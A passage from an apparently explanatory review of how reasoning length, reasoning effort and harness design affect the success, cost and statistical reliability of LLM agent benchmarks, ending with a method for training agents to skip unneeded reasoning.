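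Keep can also fail because the context window fills up. The ScienceWorld agents had a window of about 32,000 tokens. In five runs with Qwen3-4B, the kept traces filled it before the agent could make another call, and the same agent solved one of those five tasks under Drop. Wisznia and colleagues left these runs out of their cost comparisons. Space is also a problem in long web searches, even with much larger windows. Although MiniMax argues for keeping all reasoning, in its own search tests it drops all the agent's earlier replies and tool results once they take up more than 30% of the maximum context.

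The cache rule does not affect what the agent writes, so it can change which policy is cheaper but can't explain differences in success.

Some of the remaining disagreement is noise. Li and colleagues first tested GLM-Z1-32B on 40 tasks, where deleting earlier reasoning lowered its score from 53.3% to 43.3%. On the full set, the drop was 1.3 points, with a range that included zero.

Before deleting a model's reasoning traces, Li and colleagues suggest testing it on the same 200 tasks with the traces kept and with them deleted. They would keep the traces if the measured loss from deletion is clearly above 10 points. This test is cheap but would miss some serious losses. With 200 tasks, the margin of error is about 9.6 points, so the measured loss must be nearly 20 points to meet their threshold. They calculate that a model with a true loss of 15 points would meet it only about 17% of the time.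 Running all 794 tasks would roughly halve the margin of error and raise that chance to about 50%.

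## Does more reasoning per turn lead to better results?

Developers can often adjust how much a model reasons before each answer through a setting called reasoning effort. Raising it brings modest gains for some models, no clear change for others, and a severe loss for at least one. Comparing different models can suggest that more reasoning hurts, because the models that write the most reasoning sometimes solve the fewest tasks. This pattern is easy to confuse with the effect of raising a single model's reasoning effort.

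### Ten models at three effort settings

*CLASHarness* (Lai, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) made both comparisons on the same 600 tasks. Each task is set in a simulated workplace computer system where another agent's report contradicts the evidence. In one, an agent reports that new software is running properly and urges the tested agent to send users to it, while live monitoring shows it failing. The tested agent has to find out what is true, act on it and notify the right people, usually within 20 actions. It passes only if it meets every requirement, so pass rates are low. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, passed 28.7% of tasks with a limit of 40 actions.

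Ten other models ran with the 20-action limit at low, medium and high effort.

| Model | Reasoning tokens per task, low effort | Reasoning tokens per task, high effort | Pass rate, low | Pass rate, medium | Pass rate, high | Ran out of actions, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 45 | 553 | 23.5% | 25.3% | 25.2% | 0.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 301 | 1,354 | 20.8% | 23.0% | 24.5% | 1.2% |
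| Claude Opus 4.8 | 717 | 2,291 | 21.3% | 23.8% | 22.8% | 6.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 406 | 2,847 | 13.8% | 17.0% | 20.8% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 1,079 | 4,237 | 20.5% | 21.5% | 20.3% | 40.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 243 | 1,760 | 17.7% | 20.0% | 20.0% | 1.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 289 | 1,994 | 19.5% | 17.7% | 19.8% | 9.2% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 704 | 4,266 | 18.5% | 20.2% | 18.5% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1,002 | 2,359 | 8.3% | 9.8% | 12.0% | 25.3% |
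| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 3,945 | 8,826 | 13.5% | 3.2% | 3.0% | 89.2% |

At high effort, the models that wrote more reasoning generally passed fewer tasks. The rank correlation between reasoning tokens per task and pass rate was −0.697, where −1 would mean the two rankings are exactly reversed. Tokens per task also depend on how many turns the agent took. The correlation was about −0.60 for reasoning tokens per call, which is closer to reasoning per turn.

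Raising the effort of a single model gave different results. From low to high effort, the pass rate rose by 7.0 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 5, by 3.7 each for GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and by 2.3 for GPT-5.6 Terra. Five models showed no clear change, and Gemini 3.5 Flash's pass rate fell by 10.5 points. Lai and colleagues count five improved models in their discussion, but their test, which compares the same 600 tasks at both settings, supports only four. Terra's gain is the weakest of the four and would not remain statistically significant after a correction for the number of comparisons they ran.

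GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro show how both findings can be true. Each gained 3.7 points from low to high effort, so more reasoning went with better results within each model. But at every setting, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote more than Sol and passed fewer tasks, so comparing the two models makes reasoning look harmful. When they wrote about the same amount (1,354 tokens for Sol at high effort and 1,394 for Gemini 3.1 Pro at medium), Sol passed 24.5% of tasks and Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 9.8%, so something other than the length of their reasoning must explain the difference.

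A weaker model may also write more because the tasks are harder for it. Claude Opus 5, the best of the ten, wrote no reasoning on 76.3% of its calls at high effort. Cutting another model's reasoning to that level would not give it Opus 5's abilities.

The effort setting also changes how much the agent does, so it isn't a clean test of reasoning length either. All ten models took more actions per task at high effort than at low. Sonnet 5 went from 7.3 actions to 10.6, while the benchmark's reference solutions take 10.3 on average. It may have stopped too early at low effort, in which case some of its gain came from doing more of the task.

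Whether the gain is worth the cost also varies by model. Sonnet 5 cost $8.54 per solved task at low effort and $8.25 at high effort, so its extra successes offset the cost of the extra tokens. Opus 5's cost per solved task rose from $13.11 to $17.42, for a gain too small to distinguish from chance.

### The model that got worse

Most of the drop in Gemini 3.5 Flash's pass rate came between low and medium effort, where its reasoning more than doubled and its pass rate fell from 13.5% to 3.2%. It used up its 20 actions in 38.7% of tasks at low effort and 89.2% at high effort.

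Lai and colleagues attribute this to repetitive reasoning that uses up the budget, but the limit counts only actions, so reasoning can't use it up directly. The model must have used its budget on actions that didn't help, and the logs are consistent with this. At high effort, it searched its messages 2,707 times over the 600 tasks and created 187 files, while Opus 5 searched 134 times and created 669 files. Long reasoning may have led the model into these action loops, but the model may also have been stuck for some other reason and written more because of it.

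When Lai and colleagues raised the limit to 40 actions, Gemini 3.5 Flash passed 13.0% of tasks at high effort, about the same as at low effort with a limit of 20. It still ran out of actions in 44.0% of tasks, and its reasoning grew to 23,206 tokens per task.

The action limit may also have hidden gains from high effort for two of the models that showed no change. When the limit was raised to 40 actions, Gemini 3.7 Flash at high effort rose from 20.3% to 27.2%, and Gemini 3.6 Flash rose from 18.5% to 25.0%. At low effort, these models had run out of actions in only 3.0% and 1.8% of tasks, so a higher limit could have added at most that much if they had otherwise behaved the same way. With 40 actions, high effort would then have beaten low effort by at least 3.7 points for Gemini 3.7 Flash and 4.7 for Gemini 3.6 Flash. These are estimates, since the agents are told their limit and might have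 used a larger one differently. But they suggest that whether effort appears to make a difference can depend on how many actions the evaluator allows.

### Effort on nine other benchmarks

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) found similarly inconsistent results with older models. The project cost about $40,000 to run and covered nine benchmarks in coding, web browsing, science and customer service. It compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4.1 with reasoning off and at high effort, and OpenAI's o4-mini at low and high effort. The higher setting gave equal or lower accuracy in 21 of 36 combinations of model, harness and benchmark.

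The paper's abstract says higher effort reduced accuracy in most runs, which overstates the result because the 21 comparisons include ties. The count is also close to an even split, and if each comparison were a coin toss, a count of 21 or more out of 36 would occur about one time in five. A small drop counts the same as a large one, so the count doesn't show how much accuracy a developer would lose. The result is good evidence that higher effort does not reliably improve accuracy, but weak evidence that it usually reduces it.

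The "high" setting was also modest by current standards. For the Claude models, it meant a budget of 4,096 reasoning tokens. All four models are now well behind the strongest ones.

Kapoor and colleagues also found that runs using more tokens tended to be more accurate on six of the nine benchmarks, which seems to contradict the negative correlation in *CLASHarness*. But they counted all the tokens in a run, which depend heavily on the number of turns, and their models ranged from small, cheap ones without reasoning to the strongest of 2025. The sign of a correlation across models therefore depends on which models a study includes and which tokens it counts.

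### Reasoning in place of acting

An agent can reason at length about what a command would do instead of running it. In the mug game, no amount of reasoning on turn 1 can establish whether the mug is in the cupboard or the drawer, but opening the cupboard shows whether the mug is in there.

*The Danger of Overthinking* (2025) scored 4,018 recorded episodes of software agents for overthinking, meaning favoring long internal reasoning over interacting with the environment. Agents with higher scores fixed fewer software problems. Reasoning models scored nearly three times as high as other models, but success fell more steeply as scores rose among the other models.

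These correlations can't show that overthinking causes failure, because an agent may reason for longer when a problem is hard or when its attempt is already going wrong. The researchers also used the score to choose between two low-effort runs of a model, keeping the one with less overthinking. This solved 27.3% of the problems, nearly as many as high-effort runs, and cost 43% less. The score is useful for this choice even if overthinking is only a symptom of a failing attempt.

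In their logs from three benchmarks, Kapoor and colleagues found that agents that used tools to check their work, for example by writing tests for their code or comparing search results, were between 13% and 87% more likely to succeed. This is also a correlation, but these checks bring in new information. A model that rechecks its answer only in its own reasoning can't discover that a file is missing or that a command has failed.

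### What the text games found

*TEXTQUESTS* (Phan, Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 25 commercial text adventure games from the 1980s, which can take a person more than 30 hours. Each model had up to 500 turns and could see its full history. Models that wrote more tokens per turn generally got further, but the gains shrank beyond a certain length. Phan and colleagues note that many turns, such as walking from one room to another, need little reasoning. Their comparison can't test this directly, because a model's average tokens per turn doesn't show how it divided its reasoning between easy and hard turns.

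*TALES* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) examined how reasoning changes play. It compared five of the strongest model configurations without reasoning with five that reasoned, on 54 games written for human players, allowing up to 100 actions per attempt.

| Measure | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Average score (out of 100) | 10.0 | 16.2 |
| Games completed | 0.4% | 3.6% |
| Runs that still gained points in the last 25 actions | 19.5% | 33.6% |
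| Actions that the game rejected as errors | 9.7% | 6.9% |
| Runs with a repeating cycle of actions | 52.4% | 51.2% |

The reasoning models kept making progress for longer than the other models, but they fell into cycles of repeated actions about as often.

This is again a comparison between different models. The first group includes GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while the second includes GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.6, which are newer and stronger in ways other than reasoning. That probably explains part of the gap.

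The scores are also out of date. In a later version of the paper, GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort reached 24.9 after 100 actions and 66.9 after 500. The gain doesn't measure reasoning alone, because these games are widely documented and the model has seen solutions to some of them. The summary of its reasoning on the first turn of *Zork I* included "I know the classic walkthrough."

### Where long reasoning pays

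Long reasoning is most clearly useful for hard problems whose statements contain everything needed to solve them. When Tu and colleagues ended a model's reasoning after one step, this lowered accuracy only a little on school arithmetic but a great deal on competition maths. On the competition problems, the model could not get more information and had to work out the answer in its trace.

More effort can also improve results on interactive tasks. Claude Sonnet 5 passed 53 *CLASHarness* tasks at high effort that it had failed at low effort, and failed only 11 that it had passed at low effort. Its pass rate rose on both short and long tasks, by 7.2 points where the reference solution took nine actions or fewer and by 4.3 points where it took twelve or more, though the gain on long tasks more than doubled a very low rate.

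The long text games are a plausible third case, because a player has to remember where things are and plan many moves ahead. Cui and colleagues gave seven models 300 actions instead of 100, and some of the strongest gained up to 16.4% on the human-written games. Models that kept repeating failed actions on easier games gained little from the extra turns. To judge whether a model's long reasoning is worth its cost, an evaluator could therefore start by checking whether the model changes its behaviour after a command fails.

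## How does long reasoning change the cost and reliability of interactive evaluations?

Long reasoning usually makes each episode more expensive, so a fixed budget pays for fewer episodes and the score is less certain. The agent can also reach a token or time limit before it finishes, and the evaluator then records a failure even though the agent might have succeeded with a higher limit. Evaluators can save some money by running fewer tasks, though this works less well for agents than for single questions.

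### What evaluators pay

Kapoor and colleagues spent about $40,000 on their leaderboard, which covered 21,730 episodes at an average of $1.84 and about 115,000 tokens each. Each combination of model and harness attempted each task only once. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) estimates that eight attempts would cost about $320,000.

The table below shows the cost of one pass, in which one agent attempts every task in a benchmark once. The lowest and highest figures are Hugging Face's, from the leaderboard in April 2026. The medians are from *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026).

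| Benchmark | Subject | Lowest | Median | Highest | Median per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | Questions that need web search | $7.80 | $140 | $2,829 | $0.85 |
| Online Mind2Web | Using websites | $5 | $276 | $1,610 | $0.92 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | Repairing software | $4 | $163 | $1,600 | $3.26 |
| SciCode | Scientific programming | $0.12 | $67 | $625 | $1.03 |
| CORE-Bench Hard | Reproducing research results | $2 | $66 | $510 | $1.47 |
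| TAU-bench Airline | Customer service | $0.31 | $22 | $180 | $0.44 |

Model prices explain much of the spread in cost, since Claude Opus 4.1 cost 150 times as much per input token as Gemini 2.0 Flash. Higher spending did not reliably lead to better scores. On Online Mind2Web, one harness with Claude Sonnet 4 cost $1,577 and reached 40% accuracy, while another with GPT-5 at medium effort cost $171 and reached 42%.

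Those models date from 2025. More recent cost figures come from ARC-AGI-3, a set of two-dimensional puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores and costs for two harnesses. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests and summarises conversations that grow too long, a step OpenAI calls compaction.

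| Reasoning effort | Standard: score | Standard: cost | Adapter: score | Adapter: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

With the adapter, the total cost of the evaluation fell at every step from no reasoning to maximum effort. A likely reason is that an agent that reasons more on each turn wastes fewer actions, and each wasted action requires another call to the model.

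Constantin (2026) reported in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that ARC Prize revised five of its metrics after Astra's launch, so other published versions of these figures may differ. For comparison, ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 per game completed. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a harness called Tycho that scored 100% on the 25 public games for $2,986, or about $119 per game.

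### How much of the bill is repeated reasoning?

None of these totals shows what repetition costs. Each one combines reasoning, commands, observations, resent history and the extra turns of failed attempts.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) comes closest to measuring the effect on cost and reliability. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness, which deleted the model's reasoning after each action and discarded the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI then reran the games, keeping the reasoning and compacting the history instead of discarding old messages. The score, which compares the model's use of actions with a human's, rose to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI observed that the model thought for less time before each action because it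 no longer had to work out the game again each turn.

Avoiding repeated reasoning probably doesn't account for all of the sixfold saving. OpenAI changed two settings at once, and a model that plays better also needs fewer actions and so writes fewer traces. ARC Prize's runs with Astra remove part of this problem. Across 167 combinations of game and effort setting that both harnesses solved, the adapter used 49% fewer tokens, counting both input and output. Unsuccessful attempts can't explain that gap, but the harnesses still differed in both reasoning and compaction.

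Other models may not redo the reasoning they lose. In tests by Wisznia and colleagues on HotpotQA, small open models scored lower without their earlier reasoning but did not seem to write it again.

The share of the cost that comes from reasoning also depends on the harness. In the 100-turn example, the model read about 66 tokens under Keep for every token it wrote. In contrast, *Environment-Grounded Automated Prompt Optimization for LLM Game Agents* (2026) reports 1.41 output tokens for every prompt token on a game task called PutNext, and attributes this to long reasoning traces. PutNext episodes took about four times as many steps as episodes of an easier task and used about six times as many tokens.

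The wording of a task can change the cost of an evaluation. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) compared ordinary tic-tac-toe and Nim with disguised versions, such as one told as a story. The models generally wrote more tokens per move in the disguised versions, mostly reasoning, although the quality of their moves changed little. They seem to use the extra text to translate the disguised game back into a familiar one. A model that does this on every move is repeating reasoning across turns, but the token counts aren't enough to tell whether that happens.

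### Fewer episodes, wider errors

If an agent's true success rate is p and the evaluator runs n independent episodes, the standard error of the measured rate is:

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

Suppose an evaluator has $1,000 and the agent succeeds half the time. At $10 an episode, the evaluator can run 100 episodes, which gives a standard error of 5 percentage points. The 95% range extends about two standard errors either way, so the result is 50% give or take 10 points. At $2.50 an episode, the same budget covers 400 episodes, which cuts the standard error to 2.5 points and the range to 50% give or take 5.

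In the 100-turn example at Fable 5.2's prices, cutting each trace from 1,000 tokens to 200 under Keep reduced the cost of an episode from $6.91 to $2.14. With $1,000, the evaluator could then run 467 episodes instead of 144, and the standard error would fall from 4.2 points to 2.3. This assumes that the agent succeeds as often with the shorter traces. If it succeeds less often, the evaluator would get a more precise estimate, but of a lower success rate.

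Repeating the same tasks improves precision less than running new ones. Suppose a benchmark has 50 tasks drawn from a large pool, and the agent solves half of that pool 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. One attempt at each task gives a standard error of 7.1 points for the agent's success rate on the whole pool. Eight attempts at each cost eight times as much and reduce the error only to 5.9 points, because the 50 tasks may still be unusually easy or hard. Repeats help much more in estimating the agent's success rate on those particular 50 tasks, where the standard error falls from about 4.2 points to 1.5.

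Repeated runs are also the only way to find out whether an agent succeeds consistently. Hugging Face cites a customer-service benchmark on which an agent's success rate fell from 60% on a single run to 25% when it had to succeed in all eight runs. If every task had the same 60% chance of success, the agent would pass all eight runs on only about 2% of tasks, so it must have been dependable on some tasks and erratic on others.

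Cost often prevents researchers from running a model more than once on each problem. Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) introduced AutumnBench in *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries*. An agent explores a small grid world without a goal and then takes a test of how that world works. AutumnBench has 129 problems in 43 environments. Because of API costs, they ran each of five models once per problem, but they collected 20 human attempts per problem. If every problem were pass or fail, a model that scored 50% would have a standard error of 4.4 percentage points overall and 7.6 on each of the three types of problem. Some problems give partial credit, which would make the standard errors somewhat smaller.

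The single attempts also affect the comparison with people. To represent an engaged human, Warrier and colleagues took the 80th percentile of the 20 scores on each problem, so a pass-or-fail problem counts as solved if about five of the 20 people solved it. A model that solves such a problem a quarter of the time usually scores zero on its single attempt. People outperformed the models in every environment, so their lead may well be real, but its size is uncertain.

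*Benchmarking World-Model Learning* also reports that scores rose steadily with cost across the five models in 25 environments but not in the other 18. Each environment has only three problems, so one unlucky attempt could break a steady rise, and the lack of one is weak evidence that spending more doesn't help there.

*Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (2026) made a similar compromise. It tested ten agents on ten hacking challenges with three runs each, citing cost, after pilot runs had shown generally low variation. Average token use per run ranged from 8.8 million for Grok Code Fast 1 to 58.1 million for MiMo-V2 Flash.

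A small benchmark also limits which differences an evaluator can detect. Srinivasan and Menzies (2026), in *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks*, reanalysed Kapoor and colleagues' logs. They compared pairs of agents by looking only at the tasks that one agent solved and the other failed. If one agent wins all m of these tasks, the probability of a result this lopsided between two equally good agents is:

P = 2 × (1/2)^m

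If one agent solves every task that the other solves, it must solve at least six more for the difference to be significant at the 5% level. The smallest detectable gap on n tasks is therefore 6/n, or 12.5 percentage points for the 48 software-repair tasks in the analysis. The gap usually has to be larger, because each agent solves some tasks that the other fails. The best agent cost $170.78 for a pass and solved seven more tasks than one that cost $34.16, but the test found no significant difference between them. That doesn't show that the two are equally good.

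### When the cap ends the episode

Most evaluators cap the resources an agent may use, because an agent stuck in a loop could otherwise keep using more. The effect of long reasoning depends on which resource they cap.

Suppose an evaluator allows 2.5 million tokens per episode, counting both input and output. Using the figures from the 100-turn example, an agent with 1,000-token traces under Keep reaches the cap after 59 turns. An agent with 200-token traces under Keep gets 91 turns, and one with 1,000-token traces under Drop gets 111. The first agent therefore cannot complete a task that needs 70 turns, even if all three would make the same decisions.

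Time limits have a similar effect. At 50 tokens a second, generating the 100-turn episode takes 35 minutes with the longer traces and about 8 with the shorter ones. ARC Prize found that Astra's runs were about 3.7 times as fast with the adapter as with the Standard harness. A cap on the length of a single response can also end a turn before the agent issues its command.

Agents can use very different numbers of tokens under the same cap on actions. *Can AI Agents Learn Their Way to the Top?* (2026) gave several models the same number of interactions in a competition between game-playing agents. GPT6-sol used 260 million tokens and won four gold medals, while Qwen 3.8 used 1,454 million and won three.

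*R³-Bench* (2026) defines its limits more carefully, giving a model one budget for a set of problems of different difficulty. In the version without tools, the prompt states the token budget and the API enforces it. In the version with tools, the agent sees how many actions it has used and how many remain. It can still submit its answer after the budget runs out, so it doesn't fail only because it used its last action to finish the work.

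When an episode hits its cap, the evaluator learns only that the agent had not succeeded yet. Statisticians call such an observation censored, but leaderboards often score it as an ordinary failure. An older version of ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* marked tasks as incorrect when a model did not produce full outputs, and it listed only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run. That limit would have excluded every Astra run in the table above.

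In *More compute, more capability*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gradually raised agents' token budgets to measure how much caps lower their scores. About 8% of AISI's short hacking tasks were solved only with a budget of at least 10 million tokens, and some needed up to 50 million. On software-engineering benchmarks, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25%. On a benchmark of health questions, every model stopped improving within its usual budget.

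Tight token caps cut off the longest tasks first. AISI found that the number of tokens an agent needs rises roughly in line with the time the task takes a skilled person. In one simulated network attack that would take an expert about 20 hours, no model succeeded with a budget below 30 million tokens.

Token limits distort estimates of what models can do. AISI calculates an 80% time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes 80% of the time. For the strongest models on hacking tasks, this horizon rose from roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours with 50 million.

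Token caps can also change comparisons between models, because newer models gained more from extra tokens. For models released over the previous year, the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper with the larger budget. An evaluator using the smaller budget would underestimate both the newest models and the rate of progress. But newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks.

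These results do not show that long reasoning is useful, because the extra tokens also went to commands, checks and second attempts, and AISI did not separate these from reasoning. Under a tight cap, two equally capable agents could get different scores because one repeats itself more. That difference is fair when measuring what an agent can do for a given amount of money, but it makes the more repetitive agent look safer than it is when testing whether an agent can carry out a dangerous attack at all.

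Raising the cap is expensive because an agent that never succeeds uses the whole budget. At Fable 5.2's prices, 50 million input tokens cost $10 if the server can reuse all of them and $400 if it processes them all as ordinary input.

An evaluator can run the agent once with a high token cap and record how many tokens it had used when it succeeded, instead of paying for a separate run at each cap. If it succeeded after 8 million tokens, it would have failed with a cap of 2.5 million and passed with one of 10 million. This works only if the agent doesn't know its cap, since it may otherwise behave differently when the cap is small.

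### Running fewer tasks

Ndzomga proposes running new agents only on tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents solved, because tasks that every agent or no agent solves are little help in comparing agents. Across seven benchmarks, the filter removed 44% to 70% of the tasks. Hugging Face puts the saving at a factor of 2 to 3.5, compared with 100 to 200 for some single-question benchmarks.

The filter mostly preserved the order of the agents. In one of the harder tests, which involved ranking agents with an unseen harness, the best selection method for each benchmark put about 90% of pairs of agents in the right order. Predictions of the actual scores were much less reliable, so Ndzomga recommends reporting rankings instead of raw scores from the reduced set. The filter also needs 5 to 10 agents to attempt every task first. It fails when few tasks are of medium difficulty, as on SciCode,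 where only 4 of 65 were.

A smaller set of tasks also makes it harder to tell two particular agents apart. Ndzomga's filter leaves 21 of the 50 software-repair tasks. With one attempt per task, Srinivasan and Menzies' formula gives a smallest detectable gap of about 29 points. The full ranking can be roughly right even though the evidence for any one comparison is weak.

The filter's main drawback for a study of long reasoning is that it removes the hardest tasks, which are often the most expensive. In Srinivasan and Menzies' data, the 20 hardest software-repair tasks cost $4.38 per attempt, compared with $2.59 for the 27 in the middle range. The middle tasks make up 56% of the set but only about 44% of its cost, so extrapolating from them alone would underestimate the cost of the full set by about 20%. Srinivasan and Menzies recommend estimating cost from a separate random sample of tasks,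 which removed this bias on software repair.

An evaluator choosing one agent from many can stop testing weak candidates early. In successive halving, every candidate gets the same small budget, the evaluator eliminates the lower-scoring half, and the rest get a larger budget. Srinivasan and Menzies simulated this with the recorded results of 34 software-repair runs, which would cost $5,400 to test in full. With $354, the method chose an acceptable agent 80% of the time. "Acceptable" meant that the test could not distinguish the agent from the best one within the price limit, which is an easy standard to meet on a benchmark this small. Their main simulation assumed that the evaluator knew the cost of each attempt in advance. Without that knowledge, the method cost least on four of the seven benchmarks, rather than costing least or tying on all seven.

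### Counting the cost the same way

A leaderboard can plot success against cost to show what extra accuracy costs. Kapoor and colleagues do this in both dollars and tokens and mark the agents that no cheaper agent matches. *TraceBench* (2026) adds error bars for both, based on five runs of each model. Error bars matter because the apparent gains are often too small to trust. Srinivasan and Menzies compared marked agents with the next more expensive ones across seven benchmarks, and in 27 of 35 comparisons the test could not confirm that the more expensive agent was better.

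The dollar figures can also be wrong if they count some tokens twice. *A Unified Arena for LLM Agents across Diverse Eurogame* (2026), which tests agents on board games, avoids this by counting reused tokens only as part of the input and reasoning tokens only as part of the output.

For the 100-turn example under Keep, software that charged all input at the ordinary rate and then added the cost of the reused part again would report about $61 instead of $6.91. Srinivasan and Menzies found errors of this size in Kapoor and colleagues' published costs. One pass listed at $489.29 came to $41.76 when they recalculated it, apparently because the software had counted reused tokens twice. The median published cost matched their own figure, so most entries were sound.

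Old prices distort comparisons too. The leaderboard priced 16 runs of OpenAI's o3 at an earlier rate, five times the later one. The most expensive GAIA pass, at about $2,829, seems to have used o3. If it was one of the 16, it would cost about $570 at the later rate. Cottier (2025) estimated in *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* that the price of reaching a given level of performance falls 9-fold to 900-fold a year, so undated costs soon become hard to compare. *A Unified Arena* uses one price list for every agent, dated 28 August 2026. Its costs exclude the surcharge for storing a prompt, which Srinivasan and Menzies include.

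### What to report about reasoning

An evaluator who wants others to be able to interpret an interactive score should report:

- the reasoning tokens per turn and the number of turns per episode, separately for successful and failed episodes, since an average over both can hide a few very long failures;
- the effort setting, whether earlier reasoning stays in the prompt, and how the harness shortens a long history;
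- ordinary input, stored input, reused input and output as separate counts, with reasoning shown as a part of output, the price list and its date;
- every cap on tokens, actions or time, whether the agent could see it, and the share of episodes that ended there;
- the score at several budgets, or at least whether it was still rising at the largest one;
- the number of tasks and of attempts at each, with margins of error for both success and cost;
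- a measure of repetition, such as four-gram reuse, if the developer makes the traces available.

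## Can agents be made to reason less often or more briefly?

Agents can be made to reason less, at least with open models on the benchmarks tested so far. Cheng and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter model to skip reasoning on many turns. It wrote 32% to 80% fewer reasoning tokens than a conventionally trained copy and succeeded about as often. Most methods of this kind change the model's weights, so developers who use a commercial model through an API can't apply them. Those developers can still lower the effort setting or change the harness, for example by letting a cheap model choose most actions and calling an expensive one when the agent gets stuck.

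### How long does a trace stay useful?

Cheng and colleagues first measured how many later actions a single trace can support. They took successful episodes by Qwen3.5-9B on ScienceWorld and on WebShop, a simulated online shop where the agent has to find and buy a product that fits a description. For each episode they picked a cutoff turn, kept the traces up to that turn and deleted all the later ones, leaving every action and observation in place. On each later turn j, they had the model choose an action four times from the shortened history. The recovery rate is:

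Rec_j = (attempts that reproduce the original action) / 4

In the mug game, a cutoff after turn 1 leaves the four-step plan in the prompt. If the model still chooses "wash the mug" on turn 3 in all four attempts, the recovery rate is 100%, so the agent didn't need the trace r_3 to make that choice. Some traces in the experiment supported only the next action, while others supported several.

The test treats any different action as a failure, even if it is just as good as the original. It is also slow, because the model has to generate new text for every turn and every cutoff. Cheng and colleagues therefore looked for a cheaper signal. A language model assigns a probability to every token, so it can score an action that already exists without generating anything. Let ℓ(a | h) be the average log-probability of the tokens in action a, given the history h. The likelihood drop is:

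d_j = ℓ(a_j | history with all traces) − ℓ(a_j | history with the later traces deleted)

When d_j was small, the model usually recovered the original action, and when it was large, the recovery rate was lower.

### Removing one trace at a time

The likelihood drop makes it practical to go through a successful episode and delete the traces that made no difference:

1. Score every action with all the traces in place.
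2. Keep the trace from turn 1. Delete the trace from turn 2, and score the action on that turn and every later action again.
3. If no score has fallen by more than 0.001, leave the trace out. If even one has fallen further, put the trace back.
4. Move on to the next turn, starting from the episode as it now stands.

A drop of 0.001 means that the probability of a typical token in the action fell by about 0.1%, so the threshold is strict.

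Suppose the mug game lasts five turns and the procedure has reached r_3, the 400-token trace that restates the plan. The scores below are invented.

| Action | Score with r_3 | Score without r_3 | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn 3: "wash the mug" | −0.0200 | −0.0206 | 0.0006 |
| Turn 4: "go to the study" | −0.0100 | −0.0103 | 0.0003 |
| Turn 5: "put the mug on the desk" | −0.0150 | −0.0150 | 0 |

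Every drop is below 0.001, so the procedure deletes r_3. If the score for the last action had fallen to −0.0450, the drop would have been 0.03 and the procedure would have kept r_3, even though the agent didn't need it on turn 3. Checking every later action catches delayed effects that checking only the next action would miss.

The procedure is also fast because one pass over the shortened episode scores all the later actions together. Testing every trace after the first in a 30-turn episode takes 29 passes, whereas sampling four actions on each affected turn would take 1,740 generations.

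The method assumes that earlier traces stay in the prompt. Under Drop, r_3 might be the agent's only copy of the plan.

### Training an agent to skip reasoning

Cheng and colleagues call their training method RACE. It has two stages, both of which require access to the model's weights.

The first stage is fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example text. The researchers collected successful episodes from a larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, deleted the unnecessary reasoning traces with the procedure above, and fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on the edited episodes. These examples therefore show an agent that reasons on some turns and acts without reasoning on others.

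The second stage is reinforcement learning. The model attempts each task eight times, and training strengthens the text of the better attempts. Normally this includes every trace in a successful episode, whether or not it helped. RACE runs the removal procedure on each successful episode to find the unnecessary traces. It masks them, so that success no longer strengthens them, and trains the model to end its reasoning immediately on those turns. It trains on the actions and on failed episodes as usual.

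The researchers compared RACE with ordinary fine-tuning followed by ordinary reinforcement learning on the same model. In DeepSearch, the fourth benchmark in the table, the agent answers questions by searching for information.

| Benchmark | Success, standard training | Success, RACE | Reasoning tokens per episode, standard | Reasoning tokens per episode, RACE | Tokens saved | Turns without reasoning, RACE |
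|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceWorld | 74.6% | 73.3% | 2,073 | 1,403 | 32.3% | 69.7% |
| WebShop | 52.0% | 53.4% | 2,702 | 535 | 80.2% | 55.7% |
| AppWorld | 65.3% | 65.1% | 3,545 | 1,900 | 46.4% | 52.2% |
| DeepSearch | 35.8% | 35.0% | 2,163 | 822 | 62.0% | 5.8% |

The differences in success are small enough to be due to chance, since the test sets contain 400 to 1,819 tasks. At Fable 5.2's prices, an agent that skipped every other 1,000-token trace in the 100-turn example would cost $3.94 under Keep instead of $6.91.

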